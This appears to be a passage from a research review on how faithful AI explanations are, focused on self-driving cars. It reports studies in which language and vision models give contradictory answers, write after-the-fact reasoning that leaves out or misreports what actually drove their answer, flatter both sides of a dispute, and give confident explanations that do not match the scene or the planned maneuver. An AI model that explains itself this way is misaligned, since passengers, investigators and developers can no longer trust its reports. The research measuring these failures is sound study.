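Here $w_j$ is ConceptNet's own weight for the triple, and $N_{r_j}$ is the number of retrieved triples with the same relation ("is a," "used for" and so on). $N$, the sum of these counts, is the same for every triple, so it does not affect the ranking. The formula favors rarer relations. If a search for "traffic light" retrieved eight "related to" facts and two "used for" facts with equal weights, each "used for" fact would score four times as high. The method turns the top fact for each thing into a short sentence and adds it to the input. For the dirt bike, the top fact was that it is a motorcycle, and the second explanation changed to agree with the first.

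Once the models included the added facts, the search no longer found a contradictory explanation in 58% of the cases where it had previously found one, though one may still exist. On average, about 20% of the contradictions it did find in these models were new.

These percentages imply a larger improvement than the success rates in the table show. If 42 of every 100 cases remained and made up 80% of the new total, that total would be about 53, so the rate should have fallen by nearly half. On the sentence pairs, the rate for WT5-base fell by only a ninth, from 12.88% to 11.45%, and Jang and colleagues do not mark this drop as statistically significant. The 58% can't describe this result if it counts test items, as the success rate does. The rate for CAGE fell proportionally much more, from 0.42% to 0.11%, but it started from only a handful of cases. The remedy did not visibly harm the explanations,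 whose ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly.

It is also unclear why the facts helped. In one case, a model had described a dog as a bird, and retrieving the fact that a dog is distinct from a cat removed the contradiction. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals. But any extra text might have shifted the output, which a comparison with irrelevant facts could have tested. Some retrieved facts did not help. For a family with waves lapping at their feet, the method retrieved the fact that feet have fingerprints, and the model's explanation was still that the waves imply the family is not at the beach.

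### What would carry over to a car

Both studies ran their searches on text tasks rather than driving systems. The procedure could transfer to any car that answers questions, and writing the contradictory statements might even be easier, since a traffic light has only three colors and a developer could list most of the important opposites in an afternoon. Camburu's thesis gives another driving pair, in which a car accelerates "because there is no one crossing the intersection" and, in the contradictory explanation, because people are crossing it. The noun rule would work less well for driving. "I stopped for a pedestrian" and "I stopped for a cyclist" do not contradict each other, because both may have been in front of the car.

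A reverse model for driving would be harder to build because it would have to take camera images and a sentence and return a question, and there is little training data for this. BDD-X pairs driving videos with reasons but contains no passengers' questions. A developer could instead write a few hundred ordinary questions about a stop by hand, but might miss the unusual wording that brings out the contradiction. The search wouldn't work on Kim and colleagues' explainer, which doesn't accept questions, because the images have to stay fixed and there would be nothing else to vary.

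The contradictions would also be different. Unlike the statements about dirt bikes, "red" and "green" conflict only when they describe the same moment, so the search would have to run on stored images. For a car that has already stopped, the search would find only false reports about the stop, whereas in the 2018 model a contradictory explanation usually came with a changed verdict.

Background facts would help with part of the problem. Knowing that a red light means "stop" could prevent the explanation "the car accelerates because there is a red light." But the contradiction between "red" and "green" depends on the color of the light at a particular junction, which ConceptNet cannot supply. The rates of 4.51% and 12.88% are not estimates for any car.

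### Opposite answers to reversed questions

Contradictions in modern language models can be found without an elaborate search. Suppose an investigator asks a system two questions about a recorded stop: "Did the light turn red before the car began to brake?" and "Did the car begin to brake before the light turned red?" Unless the two events coincided, exactly one answer should be yes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models on 4,834 such pairs of factual questions, such as which of two films came out later or which of two places lies further south. Each model wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering yes or no.

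One pair of questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Each argument sounds reasonable when read without the other. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

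A single pair of matching answers could be an accident of sampling, so Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For example, it answered yes to one question ten times out of ten, which was right, and yes to the reversed question five times out of ten, which was wrong.
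- Across all questions of the same type, such as those asking which book is shorter, the model's answers leaned at least five percentage points toward yes or toward no. Half of the correct answers were yes, so an unbiased model would have no such lean.
- The less accurate answer erred in the direction of that lean.

The table gives the share of the 4,834 pairs that met all three conditions.

| Model | Flagged pairs | 95% interval |
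|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 6.68–8.16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 5.85–7.24% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 3.92–5.09% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% | 2.76–3.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.76–2.60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 1.70–2.49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% |
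| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.31–0.70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 0.29–0.65% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% | 0.12–0.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |

The newest of these models are from spring 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models. The rates also seem to depend on more than ability, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as accurate on these questions as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had four times as many flagged pairs.

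The low rates need caution because some questions have more than one reasonable reading, and two matching answers to such a pair may not be contradictory. Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions in five rounds, which lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that 2% of the remaining pairs, nearly 100, are still ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen rates in the table are below 2%, so leftover ambiguity could account for much of what the test flagged in those models, but it can't account for GPT-4o-mini's rate. When they restricted the test to pairs of places that lie almost due north and south, or due east and west, of each other, GPT-4o-mini still had a rate of 9.06%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 0%.

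Some of the consistency at the bottom of the table comes from models not answering. With a short reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear yes or no at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With the longest budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the number of flagged pairs rose from 2 to 12. Arcuschin and colleagues read the responses and found that in some cases the model invented grounds for an answer when reasoning at length, but declined to answer when reasoning briefly. Allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered the rate of flagged pairs from 7.42% to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but barely changed it for GPT-4o-mini (12.81%) and slightly raised it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A car's best answer to an investigator would often be "I can't tell from the recording," but allowing that answer may not be enough to get it.

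### Whether the reasons came after the answer

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the wording of a question biases the models toward yes or no, and that the models then write reasons to fit. They acknowledge that the wording may instead change which facts a model recalls. In that case the model has made a real mistake and its explanation accurately reflects that mistake, as in the example of the dog and the Husky.

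Their evidence is suggestive. In 18% of the flagged pairs, the typical model changed its argument but kept the same facts, as with the salt flat, and recalling different facts can't explain those cases. In about half of the pairs, though, the model changed only its facts, for example by citing two different release dates for one film. They argue that getting a fact right for one question and wrong for its reverse points to a motive. This is less convincing, because the test flags only pairs with a large gap in accuracy and so will tend to select this pattern.

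A further experiment used a simple statistical model to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B would answer yes to a given type of question, based on the network's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. The predictions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between question types, so the tendency to answer yes or no is partly present before the written reasoning begins. The experiment did not test whether this tendency causes the answer, which would require changing the internal state and observing the result.

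Work from 2026 has looked for similar problems without reversing questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated method that changes prompt details and finds many more cases in which the reasoning misreports or omits what affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found that factors such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish or the formality of the writing changed the outcomes, although the models did not cite them as reasons. A test with reversed questions might never reveal such omissions, just as it might never reveal that the van was missing from the car's explanation.

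A system that tries to please whoever is asking can also give opposite judgments of the same event. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, each told once from each side. A chatbot persona built to flatter users cleared both parties in 998 conflicts (62.73%), though an ordinary model's rate could be very different. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that siding with both opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgments. After a near miss, a system with this tendency might tell the passenger that the car had priority and tell the cyclist the opposite, although neither study tested a car.

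A model can contradict itself while giving nearly the same reasons each time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different test conditions, and compared the reasoning. The steps stayed very similar, and only the final statement of the deciding factor changed. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning changed significantly. A checker that compares only the reasons would miss these contradictions. For example, if a system answered yes to both of the investigator's questions, and each time wrote that the light turned red at second 12 and the car braked at second 13, the two explanations would match word for word.

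## Answers about the scene that do not come from the scene

A car that has stopped at a red light might give a green light as its reason, or a cyclist who was never there. Such an explanation is not grounded in the scene, and it can appear even if the passenger asks only one question in ordinary words. The explainer may give a reason that is commonly associated with stopping, or accept a false premise in the question. It may also read a signal for another lane, or use a later camera frame than the planner did. Researchers have measured the reliance on common associations in models that answer driving questions, and they have recorded a few cases of false premises. The lane and timing errors have so far only been inferred from how such systems work.

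### What usually goes with a stop

If nine out of ten stops in the training data happened at red lights, an explainer that ignores the images and always writes "because the light is red" will be right nine times out of ten. Its wrong answers will sound just as plausible as its right ones. One way to detect this is to remove the images and see whether the answers get worse.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Two of the 12 were specialized for driving. The paper's benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions ask what nearby road users are doing (perception), what they will do next (prediction), what the car should do (planning), and how the car will steer and change speed (behavior). Each model answered under 17 conditions: clean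 images, images degraded in one of 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or a failed camera, and completely black images.

The questions came from DriveLM, a collection based on nuScenes. "Going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of its multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement, so a model could score over 70% by always choosing it. Before using the questions, Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers and removed questions that could not be answered from a single frame.

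For open questions, another language model graded each answer out of 100. GPT-4o scored 75.75 on planning with clean images and 73.21 with black ones. On prediction, it scored 51.30 with clean images and 49.05 with black ones. It kept about 96% of its score on both tasks when the images were black. The grader also rewarded well-argued explanations, so part of this score may reflect good writing. The table avoids that problem by giving multiple-choice accuracy on perception questions, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

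| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models lost almost no accuracy, while the other three lost 20 points or more, so the habit is common but not universal. Two models fell well below the guessing rate, perhaps because they more often declined to choose. GPT-4o's accuracy on the behavior questions hardly changed either (25.5% and 24.0%), but guessing would give 25%, so it had almost no accuracy above that rate to lose. People answered 93.3% of the perception questions correctly with clean images and were clearly less accurate with damaged ones.

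The models could do well without images partly because the questions contain clues. Many specify which camera recorded an object and where it appears in the image, and when the smaller Qwen2-VL was given black images, its answers followed those positions. A passenger who asks "Why did you stop?" also tells the explainer that the car stopped, which is enough to make "the light is red" a good guess.

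Some models could recognize damage to an image but did not take it into account when answering driving questions. LLaVA-1.5 was often right when asked what was wrong with an image, yet it answered "going ahead" to driving questions under every kind of damage. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points when the question mentioned the damage. Xie and colleagues found that such questions led to more answers stating that the image did not allow a conclusion. These answers lower the score, but they are correct when a car's camera is blinded.

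A habit like this can also affect the plan. When Jain and colleagues had their model answer each question separately, their rule-based check found 56 contradictions, and 38 of them combined a crossing pedestrian with a plan to keep going or speed up. They attribute this to a bias in the model. The model was trained on DriveLM, so the bias may come from the many cars going straight in that dataset.

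### Damaged images and missing evidence

Newer models seem to use the images somewhat more. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on images degraded by glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens, including Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA that can also answer questions. On questions from French driving-theory tests, Alpamayo's accuracy was 45.5% with clean images and between 44.3% and 45.5% with degraded ones, but knowledge of traffic rules may be enough to answer many of those questions. On questions about objects in nuScenes scenes, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to between 43.6% and 47.4%, which would not happen if it ignored the images.

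The models' confidence did not always fall with their accuracy. Under glare, the accuracy of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, dropped from 42.1% to 29.5% on the nuScenes questions, while the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus this gap, or about 92% with clean images and 93% under glare.

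Sometimes the images are clear but do not contain the answer, for example because a bus hides the signal. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests this by asking each question twice. The first version comes with all the camera views and moments needed to answer it. The second leaves out something essential, so the only correct response is to abstain, and a lucky guess counts as an error. The best model without special training answered 67.31% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence. The full test also required it to abstain on the second version and mark all the relevant evidence in the images, and it passed on only 21.55% of the questions. Because marking all the evidence is demanding, the lower figure does not show how often the model failed to abstain.

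### The color of the light in several wordings

*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest numbers for traffic lights. It tested nine models small enough to run in a car, asking for the color of a light in 658 simulated images taken 10 to 50 meters from the signal. Red, yellow and green were almost equally common, so always answering "red" would have been right about a third of the time. The models named the right color in 72.7% to 82.4% of cases, and 23 human participants did so in 93.9%. The models got worse as the distance grew, while people stayed accurate.

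Theodoridis and colleagues also reworded the traffic signal question in three ways, such as "What is the current colour of the traffic signal?" This changed the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 points. Rewording other questions had a much larger effect. One model's accuracy fell by 33.2 points when "Are there any pedestrians crossing the road?" became "Do you see any pedestrians currently crossing the road?" They suspect that the word "currently" makes models more likely to answer "no."

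Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a new wording turned 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the accuracy would not move, although the model would have contradicted itself 60 times. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) measures agreement case by case, though with everyday objects instead of traffic lights. Its three main models each received eight wordings of a question about an object's color, and all eight led to the same outcome in 81.7% of cases on average. A larger model, InternVL-26B, followed the image in over 76% of cases with most wordings, but in only 55% to 57% when the question began with "Describe" or with "Can you tell me," a polite form that passengers are likely to use.

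The format of a question can also change a model's answer. *Tinted Frames* (2026) took open questions about ordinary images that a model had answered correctly and turned them into yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Three models then answered incorrectly in more than 15% of cases.

Gangisetty and colleagues found that models were 78.5% to 87.1% consistent across wordings for questions about driving in bad weather, but only 55.3% to 61.1% consistent for questions about road users at nuScenes junctions. The models had more trouble with negation. On the weather questions, five of the six answered between 36.6% and 52.2% of the negated versions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 73.4% correctly. Some of the junction questions are about traffic lights, but Gangisetty and colleagues report no separate result for color.

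Among driving VLAs, the evidence on wording concerns instructions to the car. *Language2Drive* (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 the same instruction in three wordings in the CARLA driving simulator. In 12 of the 16 cases where the model succeeded with at least one wording, it failed with another. Each wording was run only once, so chance may explain some of the failures.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent a model from misreading a light. In an example from *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026), two versions of a model, one of which reasoned in steps, answered "green" when asked for the color of the nearest lights. The paper classifies both answers as misreadings. One of the printed reasoning texts states that the highlighted region "clearly shows" the lights and that observing them reveals their color, but it never mentions a color.

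### Leading questions

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports an early test of misleading questions about driving. The test used six clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long, from BDD-A, which contains real driving, and SHIFT, which is simulated. Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about videos, received each clip with a question. It had no access to the system that steered the car, so its answers could draw on the video but not on the actual decision.

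For three clips of real driving, they asked ordinary questions about the car's actions, and the answers were correct. The three simulated clips went badly:

- One scene had no traffic light. After a deliberately misleading question, the model's answer included a red one.
- In another clip the car turned right. Asked "Why is the car making a left turn?", the model answered that it was turning left to avoid a collision with oncoming traffic.
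- In the last clip the car drove straight on through a red light. Asked about this, the model answered that the light had turned green, which it never did.

The question about the left turn has a false premise, because the car is turning right. A "why" question assumes the event is happening and asks only for a reason, so the easiest continuation is to give one. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that a passenger with impaired vision could ask such a question in good faith. They want the system to correct the passenger ("No, the car is turning to the right") or give no explanation.

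Six hand-picked clips can show that these failures occur, but not how often. The cause is also unclear, because all the ordinary questions were about real footage and all the failures involved simulated footage. The model may have understood the simulated scenes less well. Asking a neutral question about the same right turn would have helped to show whether the question or the footage was responsible.

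A question can be leading without stating anything false as fact. In a night scene from *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), the general model LLaVA was asked whether a bicycle was overtaking on the right and, if so, what the car should do. There was no such bicycle. LLaVA answered that it could not clearly confirm one but that "there might be a two-wheeled object on the right," and it recommended slowing down a little. This is only one case, but Gangisetty and colleagues provide broader evidence that some models tend to answer yes. On their nuScenes junction questions, the small model Moondream was right 92.3% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 14.2% when it was no. If this tendency extends to signals, Moondream would usually answer yes to both "Is the light red?" and "Is the light green?" Another small model, SmolVLM, leaned toward no.

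### When the action and the explanation are both wrong

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four combinations.

| Action | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The three clips of real driving |
| Correct | Incorrect | The car turns right, and the answer gives a reason for a left turn |
| Incorrect | Correct | The car runs a red light, and the answer is that the light was red and the car should have stopped |
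| Incorrect | Incorrect | The car runs a red light, and the answer is that the light turned green |

None of their clips produced a wrong action with a correct explanation, so that example is hypothetical. They consider the last combination the most undesirable, because the explanation does not help correct the fault.

The two errors are hard to notice because they are consistent with each other. A record of a lawful crossing would also show a car that kept going and a light that turned green, so a reviewer who compares the explanation with the maneuver finds nothing wrong. If the explanation had been "the light is red," the same comparison would have exposed the violation.

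If an explainer relies on habit, this combination is more likely than it would be if the two errors were independent. Suppose the explainer always names the color that fits the maneuver, red for a stop and green for driving on. If a car meets 1,000 lights and obeys 998 of them, the explainer is right 99.8% of the time without using any information from the signals. It is wrong only about the two lights the car ran. A developer who checked only the accuracy would think the explainer was excellent.

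However, an incorrect explanation can still be faithful if the car itself misread the scene. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read it as 85 mph and accelerated. They suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have warned a passenger in time. In their table this would be a wrong action with a wrong explanation, but anyone who had seen the sign could have recognized the fault from the message. A false report from a separate model such as Video-LLaVA gives no information about what the car perceived.

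### Another lane's signal or a later frame

An explainer can identify a color correctly and still report the wrong light. For example, it may report the green light for traffic going straight when the car is waiting at a red left-turn arrow. The planner may have a map that links each signal to its lanes, but a separate explainer that receives only the camera images has to infer those links and may pick the larger or nearer signal. If the two signals differ half the time and the explainer picks one at random, a quarter of its answers will be wrong even if it identifies every color correctly. The test by Theodoridis and colleagues can't detect this error because its simulated images show a single light on an otherwise empty road. A suitable test would need junctions with conflicting signals and questions about a particular lane.

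Timing can produce the same wrong answer. For example, a planner might use a new frame every 0.1 seconds, in line with the usual limit cited for Alpamayo-R1, while a separate language model takes 0.5 seconds (an illustrative figure) to produce each answer. The car starts to brake for a red light, and the light turns green 0.25 seconds later.

| Time | Light | Planner | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
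| 0.0 s | Red | Starts to brake | Still writing an earlier answer |
| 0.2 s | Red | Keeps braking | Still writing |
| 0.3 s | Green | Releases the brake | Still writing |
| 0.4 s | Green | Drives on | Takes the newest frame to explain the braking |
| 0.9 s | Green | Drives on | Outputs "because the light is green" |

The explainer read its frame correctly, but the planner had braked on an earlier one. At these rates, the explainer's frame is up to 0.5 seconds newer than the planner's, and 0.25 seconds newer on average. If the car starts braking at a random moment in a 30-second red phase, the chance that the light turns green between the two frames is 0.25/30, or about 0.8%.

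A passenger's delay matters far more. If the passenger asks five seconds after the car began to brake and the explainer uses the newest frame, the chance of an error is at least 5/30, or about 17%. Making the language model faster would hardly reduce that chance, but giving it the frame that the planner used would remove the error. But timing can't explain the clip in which Video-LLaVA reported a green light, because that light stayed red.

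A driving VLA such as Alpamayo-R1 produces its text and its trajectory from the same images, so the two should not diverge within one planning cycle. They could still diverge if the car keeps an old sentence on the display while it plans new paths. This is a possible risk with Alpamayo 2 Edge, which generates reasoning text only when needed.

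## Reasons that do not match the maneuver

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model can write that it is stopping for a red light and then plan a path that crosses the stop line at full speed. The subtitle of *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) calls this text-action divergence. A disconnect between text and action is harder to notice when the text describes a stop and the car does stop, but would have stopped regardless of the text.

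Researchers can find a mismatch by comparing the text with the path, but to learn whether the text influences the path, they have to change the text and see whether the path changes. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. False reasons did not change the planned path in one experiment, but in another they made a simulated car drive into a pedestrian.

### How the path can bypass the text

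In the Alpamayo models, the action expert that computes the path can use the images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. If the car at the light has already slowed from 10 to 8 meters per second, the action expert could continue the stop based on the motion record alone, even if the text were about a cyclist or missing.

Ordinary training may encourage a planner to ignore the text explaining its maneuver. The text, images and path in the training data all come from the same human drive and usually agree, so a planner that ignores the text loses little accuracy. Training does not penalize this unless developers add a reward for agreement between the text and the path.

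*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) turned this suspicion into the "Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis," which holds that the reasoning text is a by-product rather than a step in producing the path. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), Song's team trained its own driving models with and without several kinds of information. Planning could remain strong without the reasoning text or the images, but it got worse without the other information the models received as text.

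This comparison tests whether learning to write reasons improves a model's driving. Manalu and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST point out that it can't show whether a finished model uses the reasons it writes, because a model trained without reasons may have learned to manage in another way.

### Editing the text while the scene stays the same

The KAIST team therefore took four finished models and edited their text. The models differ in how the text can reach the path:

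- **AutoVLA** writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for short movements of the car. Everything it has written is part of the input for the next movement.
- **Alpamayo-R1** and **Alpamayo 1.5** write one sentence, and the separate action expert then computes the path.
- **ORION** answers several questions about the scene and condenses what it has processed into a single planning token, a list of numbers from which another network generates the path.

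The researchers ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM. They ran AutoVLA again, along with the Alpamayo models, on 349 recorded driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. In each scene, the model wrote its own text and planned a path. The researchers then replaced the text, kept the images, motion record and random seed the same, and had the model plan again. The table shows their five edits applied to the sentence "Stop because the light ahead is red."

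| Edit | What happens to the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing is left | (empty) |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length | ". . . . . . . ." |
| Swap | A decision from another scene | "Nudge left to pass the parked truck." |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision | "Accelerate because the light ahead is green." |
| Negate | A fixed template reverses the decision | "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to stop." |

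A planner might react to any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each original text, and they subtracted the paraphrase's effect from that of the edit:

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the scene, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase. $D$ is the distance between two paths, such as the ADE. Suppose the paraphrase "Come to a halt, since the signal is red" moves the path by 0.2 meters and the edit "Accelerate because the light ahead is green" moves it by 0.8 meters. The effect of the changed meaning is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 meters.

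To judge whether such a number is large, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. If blanking moved it by 3 meters in this example, the text effect would be 20% of the blanking effect. The next table gives the average ADE effects as a share of each model's blanking effect.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blanking response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
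| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

Removing AutoVLA's and ORION's text affected their paths more than changing its meaning did. When the researchers replaced ORION's decision with a different one, its path changed slightly less than when they only paraphrased the decision. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both datasets, so the effect is not specific to DriveLM.

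Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the content of the text moved its path by 14% to 19% of the blanking response, while deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can apparently plan much the same path from the images and the motion record alone, but a false sentence still shifts it. Alpamayo-R1 reacted strongly only to the rewritten decisions.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. This seems right for AutoVLA and ORION. For Alpamayo 1.5, it depends on how much effect one expects a sentence to have. Rewriting a single sentence has a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, which is not obviously weak, since blanking them removes the lane markings, the traffic and the signals all at once.

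The averages may also come from large changes in only a few scenes. For the car at the light, the ADE between stopping at the line and driving on was 11 meters. If a false sentence made the car drive through the junction instead of stopping in one scene out of 17, and changed nothing in the other 16, the average would be about 0.65 meters. Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 0.64 meters for the rewritten decisions. The ADE also doesn't measure the direction of a change, so some of these paths may have changed without matching the maneuver in the new sentence.

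### Removing the object that the text names

The same team also edited the images. If a model wrote that it was slowing for a stopped truck, they erased the truck from every camera frame and had the model produce a new explanation and path. This tests whether the explanation depends on what is in the images, and whether the path changes along with the explanation.

An erased object can leave behind a shadow or reflection. Five annotators compared three image-editing tools, and the team chose the one that also removes these traces. It scored 4.61 out of 5 on average. The team discarded a scene if, for example, the red glare of an erased vehicle's taillights remained on the road. This left 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

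After the removal, none of the new texts treated the erased object as still there. This is better than the results with blank images might suggest, and it means these models do use the images when they name an object. However, the planned paths did not always change when the text did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated text about nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. Without the truck, it generated text about nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the planned path stayed roughly the same.

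Manalu and colleagues inspected all the cases by eye but do not report how many had such a mismatch. The example also does not show which output was wrong. If there was no reason to move sideways in either version of the scene, the planner may have been right to ignore both sentences.

### Stated direction and planned direction

In a simpler test that needs no editing, Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, then checked which side its planned path ended on. ORION produced too few such statements to be judged.

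| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction matched the path no better than chance. The median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 meters apart, compared with 7.06 meters for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

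This result may be an artifact of the measure. The paper describes it only as the "lateral endpoint" and mentions no correction for the shape of the road. If the researchers measured the endpoint from the car's initial heading, a car that moves left within a lane that curves right can end up to the right of that heading. Text saying that the car moves left would be correct, but the test would count it as a contradiction.

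Curves in the road might explain a result this close to chance. Suppose that Alpamayo 1.5 always did what it wrote. Agreement would still fall to about half if, in nearly every scene, the road's curve alone determined whether the path counted as left or right, at random. Curves could have that much effect because the paper's examples from Alpamayo 1.5 are nudges around a truck or some barricades. A nudge may shift a car by only a meter or so, and a gentle curve can shift it more than that over six seconds. The car may also have returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the planned path.

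AutoVLA's text and path agreed in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset, so the measure can detect agreement there. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. AutoVLA's text committed to a side in about half as many scenes as Alpamayo 1.5's, and the 7-meter gap on DriveLM suggests that many of its statements were about turns, which a curve in the lane would rarely obscure. AutoVLA also received a driving instruction, which could have led its text and its path to the same side independently.

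The test shows that the words "left" and "right" in Alpamayo's text do not predict where the path ends relative to the measure's zero line, but it does not establish that Alpamayo 1.5 contradicted itself in the other 84 scenes. Settling that would require measuring the paths from the center of the lane and checking the whole path instead of only its end.

### Knowing which objects matter

A text can also fail to match the maneuver because it names something that had no bearing on it. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, give the example of a car approaching a junction with a green light overhead, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the right shoulder. They sort the three by their effect on the approaching car:

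- The green light is *active*. An object is active if the car's speed, acceleration or change of heading would now be different had the object been absent for the past two seconds.
- The pedestrian is *dormant*. A dormant object has no effect yet, but a single physically possible change within half a second, such as a step onto the road, would make it active.
- The parked car is a *distractor*, because it is visible but neither active nor dormant.

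These definitions are stricter than most, but they work poorly when a car has two sufficient reasons to stop, such as a red light and a crossing pedestrian. The car would still stop if either one were removed, so under a literal reading of the definitions, neither reason is active.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about 850 nuScenes scenes. A language model proposed the causes in each scene, and people reviewed the proposals and corrected 46% of them. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with three of the answers.

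Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, was the most accurate at 70.6%. The best driving VLA, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, although its language model comes from the same Cosmos-Reason family. Answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong, so a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean the model had the causes backwards.

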